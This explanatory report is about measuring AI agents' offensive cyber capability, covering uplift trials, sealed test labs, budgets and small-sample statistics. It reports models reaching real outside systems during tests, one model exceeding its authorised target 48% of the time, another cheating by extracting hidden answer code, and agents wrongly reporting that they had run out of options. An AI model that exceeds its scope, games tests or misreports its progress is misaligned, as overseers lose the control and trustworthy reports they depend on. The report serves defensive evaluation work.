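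The agent working alone outscored the average person in either group, yet it never reached an internal network. It kept finding more weaknesses in one application in the outer zone. When one participant's agent stalled on the same application, the participant sent it to a different one and got into an internal network. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to keep looking, and it later reached the internal systems. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

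Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models together can do what neither easily does alone. The participants' sessions support this, but the comparison with the agent alone is weak because it was run only once. Seven of the 20 people with the agent also failed to get in, so if the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting in, a single run would fail about one time in three.

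The fourth row matters more for hired testers than for criminals, who have no permitted scope to respect. When a company hires testers, an agent may attack systems that the company never agreed to expose. Four participants accounted for 87% of the AI group's 505 attempts outside the scope, but the problem was widespread even without them.

The two trials don't show that AI went from nearly useless to attackers in January to very useful in November, because they differed in more than the model. RAND tested novices and technical people, while Yu and colleagues tested people with hands-on experience of penetration testing. RAND's participants used chatbots that often refused to help, whereas Yu's had an agent that acted for them and rarely refused. RAND mainly counted completed attacks, while Yu and colleagues added up findings, a measure on which almost everyone can improve. Any of these differences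 could explain part of the gap in results, and so could the newer model.

Yu's result may also overstate uplift. In a survey for the same paper, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used language models in that work during the previous year. If the trial's participants were similar, those in the control group had to work for a day without tools they normally rely on. They may have done worse than testers who had never depended on a model.

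### What people add, and how far they resemble attackers

Testing the agent alone would have given the wrong impression of this network. Its score of 76 would have looked alarming and its failure to reach the internal systems reassuring, but neither result would have shown that an experienced person could use the same agent to get in most of the time. Trials with people also show which attackers benefit from the agent. A company worried about many amateur attackers needs to know whether the agent helps beginners get started, while one worried about a professional gang needs to know whether it helps experienced people get further.

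The participants are still volunteers. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers cannot recruit the attackers they most want to study, so studies use students or professionals whose motives and constraints differ. Yu's participants each received about $150 regardless of how well they did, whereas a criminal who expects a large ransom may keep trying for weeks, with or without a model.

Volunteers may try less hard than real criminals, which could bias the result in either direction. If part of RAND's onboarding uplift came from motivation, a determined criminal would gain less from a model than the volunteers did. But a criminal might gain more by spending far longer learning to use the model well. Researchers could pay participants by results to make them try harder, though Paskov and colleagues note that this also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

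The participants also know which group they are in. Someone with a model may try harder because they expect it to work, and someone without one may give up early. For a company this is only partly a flaw, since criminals also act on their expectations about AI.

The tasks in a trial may be as unrepresentative of real attacks as the participants are. A researcher on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" A trial of a single step can still be useful if that step resembles the real one. But researchers can study only a few routes to an attack, and finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

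Most trials are also small. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. When researchers divide a sample of that size by skill level and task, they can distinguish only large effects from chance.

Trials with people also go out of date quickly. RAND's participants used models from August 2025, and the results appeared on 28 May 2026. Within a month, Sperisen and colleagues reported that newer agents could solve every one of the challenges in under an hour. To repeat the trial with those agents, RAND would have had to recruit new participants, who might by then have been better at using AI than the first group. A tester who leaves people out can rerun the same task the day a new model appears.

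## Testing a model acting alone

When a model is tested alone, the tester makes choices that a human attacker would otherwise make, such as which tools to use, how much to spend and when to give up. These choices can determine whether the model succeeds, so readers need to know them to interpret its success rate. The invented wholesaler, which wants to know how often an agent can gain administrator rights on machines like its own, should make and record these choices before the first run.

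### A sealed lab

An agent good enough at hacking to be worth testing can also do real damage. In 2026, models reached real outside systems during misconfigured tests, as Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online.

The wholesaler therefore needs to cut the connection itself. Most leading models run on their developer's servers, so part of the set-up has to be online. The wholesaler can put the harness on a separate machine that passes the model's commands into the lab and the results back out. The lab machines themselves should have no route to the internet or the company's network, and a member of staff should try to reach both from inside the lab before the first run. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*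 (2026) describes similar precautions for its Astra model, including restricted network access and monitoring that can interrupt a risky run.

Models differ in how often they go beyond their authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of this in which a model faces a difficult or impossible hacking task. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A company with a small testing budget can't check every model for this in advance, so it should build the lab for the models most likely to do it.

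Isolating an agent from the internet can make it look weaker than it is, because it cannot look up a manual or download a tool as a criminal's agent could. Providing copies of common tools and documentation inside the lab partly offsets this.

The tester also has to restore every machine to a clean copy after each run. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target. Without a reset, the later model's score would include some of the earlier model's work.

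### A goal that a program can check

The tester should not rely on an agent's own report that it has succeeded. For this reason, Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, scores its tests from network traffic and machine logs. The wholesaler can use a simpler method. Before each run, a program writes a new random string into a file that only an administrator can read, and the run counts as a success only if the agent returns that string. Because the string is new, the agent cannot have obtained it from training or an earlier run.

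A tester must also decide whether to plant a weakness for the agent to find. A planted weakness guarantees that the task has a solution, so a failure can be attributed to the agent. But the designer may have made it easier to find than the weaknesses in real systems. Irregular plants no weaknesses in FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the model instead gets a goal that the tester can verify. A success is then stronger evidence that the agent can attack real systems, but a failure may only mean that there was nothing to find.

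The wholesaler can avoid most of this problem by copying the settings of its real machines, including any mistakes its staff have made. If neither the agent nor the existing tool gains administrator rights on a machine, that result is useful even if the machine has no weakness.

### Tasks the model has not seen

If the solution to a task was in a model's training data, the model may be able to repeat it without being able to solve a new task of the same kind. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a particular problem for tests that use well-known software flaws, because people publish detailed accounts of how to exploit them.

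ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, both without the safeguards of the public service. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to older flaws might have affected these results, so it built another version from flaws of the previous three months, June to August 2026. On that version, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%.

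The two scores don't show how much of the 61-point fall is due to memorisation, because the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the second test, which it can't have memorised. The relative gap between the models is wider in the second version. GPT-6 Astra's score is about 1.3 times GPT-5.6 Sol's on the old flaws and seven times as high on the recent ones.

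An attack that a model has memorised can still harm a company. If a company's server has gone a year without updates, a model that has memorised how to exploit last year's flaws is dangerous to it, and the older version of ExploitBench may be closer to that company's situation. A company that patches within days should give more weight to the newer version. The wholesaler's own test depends mostly on how its staff have set up their machines, and that information is unlikely to be in any model's training data. To keep it out, the wholesaler should not publish the lab's details, and should check that the model's provider won't train on the records of the test.

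### Safeguards and harness

Ideally, the wholesaler would test the same model with its safeguards on and off, since the difference between the two success rates would show how much protection the safeguards give.

Refusal rates are a poor substitute for that comparison. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of attacks that Astra's safeguards stop could be higher than 91.5%, because a long attack may need dozens of forbidden answers and one refusal at the wrong moment could end it. It could also be lower, because an attacker can rephrase a request many times, or do the forbidden step without the model and ask for help with the rest.

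A wholesaler is unlikely to get a leading commercial model with its safeguards off. It can instead run an open-weight model, which will be somewhat less capable. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an AISI comparison on 70 hacking tasks in which two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the leading closed models of four to five months earlier. If the wholesaler uses a commercial model anyway, it should count refusals separately from failed attempts, because a different model might not refuse a criminal's requests.

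The harness should be chosen as carefully as the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a ranking in which a cheap harness was enough to close the gap between models. The wholesaler should choose a harness that a moderately skilled criminal could obtain and use the same version throughout. It should also give the agent the existing tool that serves as the baseline, since a real attacker would have it too.

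### How much the agent may spend

AISI's results on its range The Last Ones show why the budget matters. The range simulates a network of about 20 machines in four sections, and its 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

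Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still getting further with more tokens when it reached that limit, and AISI expected further improvement beyond it. The success rate of 3 in 10 therefore applies to that limit, and an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might have done better.

A low token limit can hide an ability completely. On AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At least half of the model's runs there would have counted as failures under the 50 million token limit AISI uses for its harder capture-the-flag tasks. Estimates of progress over time have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. That estimate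 assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, about 3% of what the median Zero Energy run used.

The limit is best based on what the attacker can afford. A gang that hopes for a $200,000 ransom will not give up after spending $50 on a model. The wholesaler might allow several hundred dollars per run and record how much money and time the agent had used when it succeeded. The wholesaler can then calculate the success rate for any lower limit without rerunning the test.

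The estimated cost of a successful attack should include failed runs. If each run costs $100 and three in ten succeed, an attacker pays about $333 per success.

### How many runs

An agent may take a different route each time it attempts a task, so one run can easily mislead, and even ten leave a lot to chance. In a later test, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That is one fewer than Mythos Preview, too small a difference to rank the two models.

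Testers summarise repeated runs by the average success rate or by the share of scenarios the model solves at least once, and the two can differ widely. On CyScenarioBench, the set of simulated campaigns built by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average but solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. The share solved at least once is the better guide to risk if failed attempts go unnoticed, because an attacker can keep trying, while the average is more useful if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

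Calculating the effect of retries from a model's average success rate can give a badly wrong answer. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the model would have solved 96% of them within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴), but it solved 68.7%. The chance of success varied between tasks, and retries achieved little on those the model was very unlikely to solve.

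This means ten runs on one machine would mostly measure how hard that machine is. If the wholesaler can afford 50 runs, it would do better to run the agent five times on each of ten machines.

The organisation should also decide in advance how to treat broken runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs on Zero Energy, and an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the fault as unrelated. If so, leaving the run out is reasonable. But if an agent crashes the machine it is attacking, the run should count as a failure, because the same thing could happen to a real attacker.

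### Reading the logs

A program can check whether the agent reached the goal, but someone has to read the logs to find out how. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model's result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and believes that the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

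Cheating is harder to define in a hacking test, because attackers look for ways in that nobody intended. A workable rule is to ask whether the shortcut would exist on the wholesaler's real systems. If the agent gains administrator rights through a careless setting that the wholesaler copied from its own machines, the run counts as a success, even if nobody knew about the setting. If the agent reads the secret string from the program that marks the test, or uses a weakness that the lab's builders introduced by accident, the wholesaler should report the run separately and leave it out of the success rate.

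Automated searches help with large numbers of logs but can miss incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 test records initially missed one of the four cases in which its models had got into outside systems. A company with 50 runs can have someone read every success and many of the failures.

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with what the test is supposed to measure, so it is worth reading how it failed. Cooling Tower, another AISI range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a plant. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but AISI explained that the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the network, before it reached the industrial part. A power company could therefore learn almost nothing from this result about the model's ability to attack industrial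 equipment.

That comfort would have been brief, because a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A tester mainly interested in industrial systems can start some runs inside the industrial part, so that the model is tested there even if it couldn't get past the earlier obstacles. Similarly, the wholesaler starts its agent with the ordering application's limited permissions so that it can measure the second step of the attack whether or not the agent could manage the first.

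### Zero Energy

The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a route that its designers planted. AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps to find out whether models could also break into a network that competent people had tried to secure. The NCSC helped review the range's security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives many of the details. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research parts each have their own system of accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software on the machines looks for malicious activity.

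Each agent started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI gave it only a goal, which was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. A program can easily check whether the agent has recovered it.

AISI tested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as the two Astra models. Constantin gives the number of runs.

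| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Those figures made headlines, but a company should plan around the medians. It should also look at how the models got in. They formed hypotheses about the secured services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A defence that relied on attackers using only familiar techniques would have worked poorly here.

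The test conditions made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't apply to the public versions. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to what it found. How much that absence matters to a company depends on the hours its own security staff work. If they leave at 6 p.m. and an attack starts then, an agent working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace would finish at about 9.25 the next morning. A firm with round-the-clock monitoring would have the whole night to catch it.

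AISI also turned off some of Windows' protections because they worked badly with the software that simulated the machines. One of them, Credential Guard, makes it harder to steal stored login secrets, so turning it off may have made the attack easier. The machines had only the security updates released before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that installs updates promptly would have been better protected than this network, but one that installs them every three months might not have been.

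The last problem was a mistake in the router's settings. It let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but they effectively began as intruders who already had a foothold. Zero Energy therefore provides much better evidence about what a model can do once inside a network than about whether it can get in. Thesis9 reports that AISI will test starting outside and starting inside separately in the next version. The flaw matters less to the wholesaler, which is interested in an intruder who has already got in.

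The network was small, which could have affected the result in either direction. It had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so the agent had fewer weaknesses to find but also less to search through.

AISI recommends treating the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might have done more with a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance. The result is a fair minimum for what the models can do on this network, but not for their success against a real company, which may have fewer weaknesses and a security team on duty.

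AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failure is also less conclusive than it looks. The Astra results do rule out one explanation for the failure, that the network had no way in.

### When a test becomes too easy

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models all score near 100%, because it can no longer show which of them is better or how fast they are improving. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, so GPT-6.2 Astra could not score higher even if it were ten times as capable. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI had moved from public capture-the-flag challenges to its own ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. Less than two years later, AISI has to replace those ranges too.

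A test can also be too hard, so that every model scores zero. Irregular's tests of two models include examples of both problems.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: whole campaigns | 27% | 59% |
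| FrontierCyber: easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges overall, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The first row alone shows only a slight improvement. Neither model solved an elite challenge, though one may be much closer to doing so than the other.

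Both models scored about 50% on evasion, so the test had plenty of room to show an improvement, but there was almost none. This is mildly good news for companies that rely on detecting intruders, although it comes from one set of tasks and two models from the same developer.

The FrontierCyber rows also show how hard it is to judge difficulty in advance. Irregular grouped the challenges by expected difficulty, yet both models did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. A company that sees a model fail "medium" tasks could be wrong to assume that it will also fail harder ones.

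The label "hardened" needs the same caution. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network every time. Both findings can be true because the targets differ. Irregular's challenges use individual products, where success may require a previously unknown flaw. An attacker targeting a network can choose from many products and settings, and some protections were off on Zero Energy.

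A test that is too easy can also rank models misleadingly. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in the comparison that The Decoder reports, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Success rates on Zero Energy distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but not the Astra models from each other. Those two still differ in time and cost, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 40% as much. Testers can therefore get more use out of a saturated test if they keep recording time and cost.

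A developer that wants to compare models will replace an easy test with a harder one so that the scores spread out. The wholesaler should be slower to do so, because a lab with better-protected machines would no longer resemble the wholesaler's network. If the agent gains administrator rights on nearly every machine in the lab, and those machines are faithful copies, the wholesaler should keep the result and start fixing the real machines.

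## What a small sample can and cannot show

Before the wholesaler acts on its agent's score, it needs to know how much of that score could be luck.

### The range around a success rate

AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished the simulated network The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Its true success rate is the share of attempts it would finish if AISI could repeat the test forever. The best single estimate of that rate is 30%, but a model with a true rate of 15% or 50% would also finish exactly 3 of 10 attempts fairly often.

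Testers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The exact method includes every rate at which the observed result would not be too unlikely. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, it gives a range of about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, a model would succeed three or more times in less than 3% of such experiments. At 65%, three or fewer successes would be about as rare.

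The true success rate is also uncertain when a model succeeds or fails in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardened network Zero Energy 12 times out of 12. A model with a true rate of 74% would do that just under 3% of the time (0.74¹² ≈ 0.027), so the interval runs from about 74% to 100%. After ten failures in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 31%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten about 2% of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.024). If a company concludes from those ten failures that the model cannot do the task, it could be wrong about a model that succeeds nearly one time in three.

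Many reports use a simpler formula, which sets the interval at the success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the true rate. For a success rate p over n independent runs, it is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach, which relies on having many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked it on simulated test results with a known true rate. Even with 100 tasks, the "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer tasks. If a model succeeds on every run or fails on every run, the interval has zero width and so shows no uncertainty, even after only a dozen runs.

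| Result | Simple formula | Exact method | Wilson method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 76% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 39% | 21% to 40% | 22% to 40% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson method because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also reports that the Wilson method did well on small pass-or-fail samples. Either method is fine for a company's purposes. The number of runs matters much more, and halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs.

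Comparisons between two small samples are even less reliable. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would happen 37% of the time.

A small sample is enough to show a very large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra solved it twelve times. Even three failed runs by Sol would have been convincing, because all three failures would fall to the older model by chance only once in 455 times.

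### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The power of a trial is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the model really does have an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a trial that compares success rates in two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

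Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power.

RAND's trial measured gains of 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. If 20% of each control group succeeded, a figure assumed here for illustration, a trial would need 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2356) ÷ 0.0324, or about 96 people per group, to detect a rise to 38%. Detecting a rise to 25% would take about 1,090 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The required size also depends on the control group's success rate. An 18-point rise from 2% would take about 44 people per group, and one from 50% about 113.

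RAND's trial would have had only a 43% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 38% if its participants were split evenly into groups of about 39.

The confidence interval is therefore more useful than the significance test. With 39 people per group and the same assumed 20% success rate without the model, an observed gain of 18 points has a 95% interval from about −2 to +38 points. The interval includes zero, so the result isn't statistically significant, but it is as compatible with the model nearly tripling the novices' success rate as with the model having no effect. A company that read "no significant uplift" as "no uplift" would ignore most of the interval, which lies above zero.

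Detecting a large effect takes far fewer people. In Yu's trial of experienced penetration testers, 3 of 20 people reached an internal network without a model and 13 of 20 with one. By the same formula, about 12 people per group would be enough to detect a true rise from 15% to 65%.

The calculation also works for comparisons between models. In an example with plausible but invented numbers, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 independent questions. Hacking tests rarely have that many tasks, so they can reliably detect only much larger differences.

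An easy way to make the comparison more precise is to give both models the same tasks and analyse the difference task by task, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. In Miller's example, this cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. The wholesaler can do the same by running its agent and the existing tool on the same machines.

### More runs or more targets

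More runs on one machine or range show only how reliably the model succeeds there, so the wholesaler does better to spread its 50 runs over ten machines. The table shows how much this reduces the standard error of the agent's average success rate across all the wholesaler's machines. It assumes that the agent's chance of breaking in varies evenly from 0% to 100% across those machines, as Miller assumes for test questions.

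| How the tester spends the runs | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 runs on 1 machine | 50 | 29 points |
| 5 runs on each of 10 machines | 50 | 11 points |
| 1 run on each of 50 machines | 50 | 7 points |
| 50 runs on each of 10 machines | 500 | 9 points |

Ten times as many runs on the same ten machines reduce the error only from 11 points to 9, because most of the remaining error comes from which ten machines the tester happened to pick. One run on each of 50 machines gives the best estimate of the average, but it can't distinguish a machine that is always breached from one that is breached half the time. Five runs on each of ten machines is a reasonable compromise for a company that also wants to know which machines to fix first. If the company has only three machines of a certain kind, it can test all three and doesn't need to generalise to others.

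GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy all tested the same network, so they are a sample of one for questions about company networks in general. The interval of 74% to 100% accounts only for chance variation between runs. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its 70 narrow tasks, because it has fewer ranges.

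Statisticians can also estimate the two kinds of variation separately. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST, the US standards agency, recommends models that divide the variation in scores into its sources and estimate how difficult each task is. These models help only if the tester has run several tasks, several times each.

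### Tasks that resemble each other

Adding tasks helps less if the new ones are closely related to the old ones, because a model that solves one task in a cluster of related tasks will often solve the rest.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a score varies when maths problems share templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one random selection to the next. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

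A standard way to convert clustered tasks into an equivalent number of independent ones is to divide the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. This correlation is 0 if results in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always identical.

*RangeFactory* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,148 simulated networks, built from 287 attack chains in four settings each. If results on the four versions of a chain were as correlated as those on Qiu's maths variants (ρ = 0.74), the 1,148 networks would give about as much information as 360 independent ones. If the correlation were only as high as for programming tasks from the same software project, where Qiu found a typical ρ of 0.034, they would give as much as about 1,040. The tester has to estimate ρ from data, and Qiu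 found that results from a few earlier models on the same tasks were usually enough to plan a test of a new one.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for these relationships. On one reading test, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But they are unreliable with few clusters, and with one cluster there is no variation between clusters to measure.

Attempts by the same person also form a cluster. The 101 attempts in Che's trial came from 38 participants, so they amount to fewer than 101 independent observations. An analysis that ignored this would make the result look more certain than it was.

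### Retries

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try has a 30% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes five tries has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵).

Independence is a strong assumption, and it often fails for two reasons. One is that attempts can share a cause of failure. Suppose the model always gets into the 30% of companies that run a certain product and never gets into the rest. Its average success rate is still 30%, but five tries at any one company are no more likely to succeed than one.

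Detection can also reduce an attacker's chance of success over repeated tries. Suppose that after each failed try there is a 50% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out permanently. The chance of success within five tries is then about 46% instead of 83%. This chance depends partly on the company's own monitoring, and a test without defenders cannot measure that effect.

GPT-5.6 Sol gained less from repeated attempts on SRE-Bench than it would have if the attempts were independent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found the same with programming agents, which ran ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If its attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. Instead, it solved 52.9% at least once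 and 15.5% every time.

Repeats of the whole test also gave different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times, and even with 500 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Scores still varied when the models were set to choose their most likely output each time.

Retries also magnify uncertainty about the success rate. The 3-in-10 result is consistent with a true rate of 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five independent tries could be anywhere from about 29% to over 99%.

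A single run may already contain retries. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers at AISI let models submit up to 999 answers within one run on tests in fields such as mathematics and software. They also compared one long run with several short ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped most on written questions and least on tasks where the agent's earlier changes to its environment persist. Hacking is the second kind of task, so an attacker with a fixed budget may do better with one long attempt than with five short ones.

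### Choosing the right measure

A company can calculate several headline figures from the same runs and should pick the one that matches its question. The table uses a 30% chance per attempt and a cost of $100 per run.

| Measure | Value | Risk question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 30% | How likely is an attack to work if the first failure alerts us? |
| At least one success in five attempts | 83%, if independent | How likely is a patient attacker to get in if nobody notices the failures? |
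| Cost per success | $333 | How many successful attacks could a gang afford? |

A company that wants to use an agent to check its own systems needs the agent to find the weakness every time, so the relevant figure is the share of tasks solved in all five attempts.

A model that succeeds less often can still cost less per success, and a small sample can hide this. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. If Opus succeeded in 30% of runs and DeepSeek in 2%, each success would cost about $283 with Opus and $60 with DeepSeek. But in a test of ten runs, DeepSeek would have an 82% chance of failing every time, so a tester might dismiss it even though a gang should prefer it for its lower cost per success.

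The 2% is invented, though. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its true chance of finishing may be zero. If it is zero, no number of cheap runs would produce a finished attempt.

Cost per success is also only as precise as the success rate used to calculate it. If the $333 comes from 3 successes in 10 runs, the confidence interval is about $150 to $1,500.

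### Choosing results after the fact

All these calculations assume that the tester reports whatever happened. If the tester chooses what to report after seeing the results, even a correctly calculated interval will mislead.

The easiest way to go wrong is to try several harnesses, pick the best and report the score that got it chosen. Suppose a tester tries five harnesses for ten runs each, and the agent's true success rate is 30% with all of them. The best of the five scores will average about 47%, and more than half the time it will be 50% or higher. Searching for the best harness is reasonable, because a real attacker would do the same, but the tester should then run the chosen harness again, preferably on new machines, and report the new score.

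The same thing happens with single runs, such as the five-hour run on Zero Energy that made headlines. The fastest of twelve runs will usually be quicker than the fastest of three, even with the same model.

Leaving out runs has a smaller effect. The exact interval for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes on Zero Energy starts at about 72% without the run that a fault stopped, and at about 62% if that run counts as a failure. Readers can check this only if the tester discloses the missing run.

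Similar selection can occur in trials with many outcomes. If a model has no effect and a trial makes 18 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one is statistically significant is 60% (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.28%. This reduces false positives but makes real effects harder to detect, so the trial that needed 96 people per group would now need about 180. Researchers can avoid needing the larger sample by naming one main outcome in advance.

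*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, is a good example to follow. It labels each analysis as planned, exploratory or added after the runs. For one set of comparisons it uses the Holm correction, which applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result and gradually looser ones to the rest.

Selection between studies is harder to see. Suppose a model truly raises people's success rate from 20% to 25%, and many teams run trials with 39 people per group. A team whose control group succeeds 20% of the time will get a significant result only if it observes a rise of at least about 20 points, four times the true effect. If only the teams with significant results publish, a company that reads every published trial will still greatly overestimate the uplift.

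### What a report should state

Miller suggests printing the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error alongside each score. The AISI researchers behind *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* add that a score should come with the budget and rules that produced it, and preferably with scores at other budgets. For a small hacking test, a company should expect at least the following:

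1. The number of runs and successes on each task, plus any runs the tester left out and why.
2. The number of distinct tasks, networks or participants, and which tasks are variants of one another.
3. A 95% interval, the method behind it, and whether it covers only repeat runs or also the choice of tasks.
4. The baseline's result under the same conditions, with an interval for the difference.
5. The smallest difference the test had an 80% chance of detecting, especially if the tester found no significant effect.
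6. The model version, harness and safeguards, the limits on tokens and time, and whether the agent could resubmit answers or learned that an answer was wrong.
7. The median time and cost of a successful run, and the cost per success with failed runs included.
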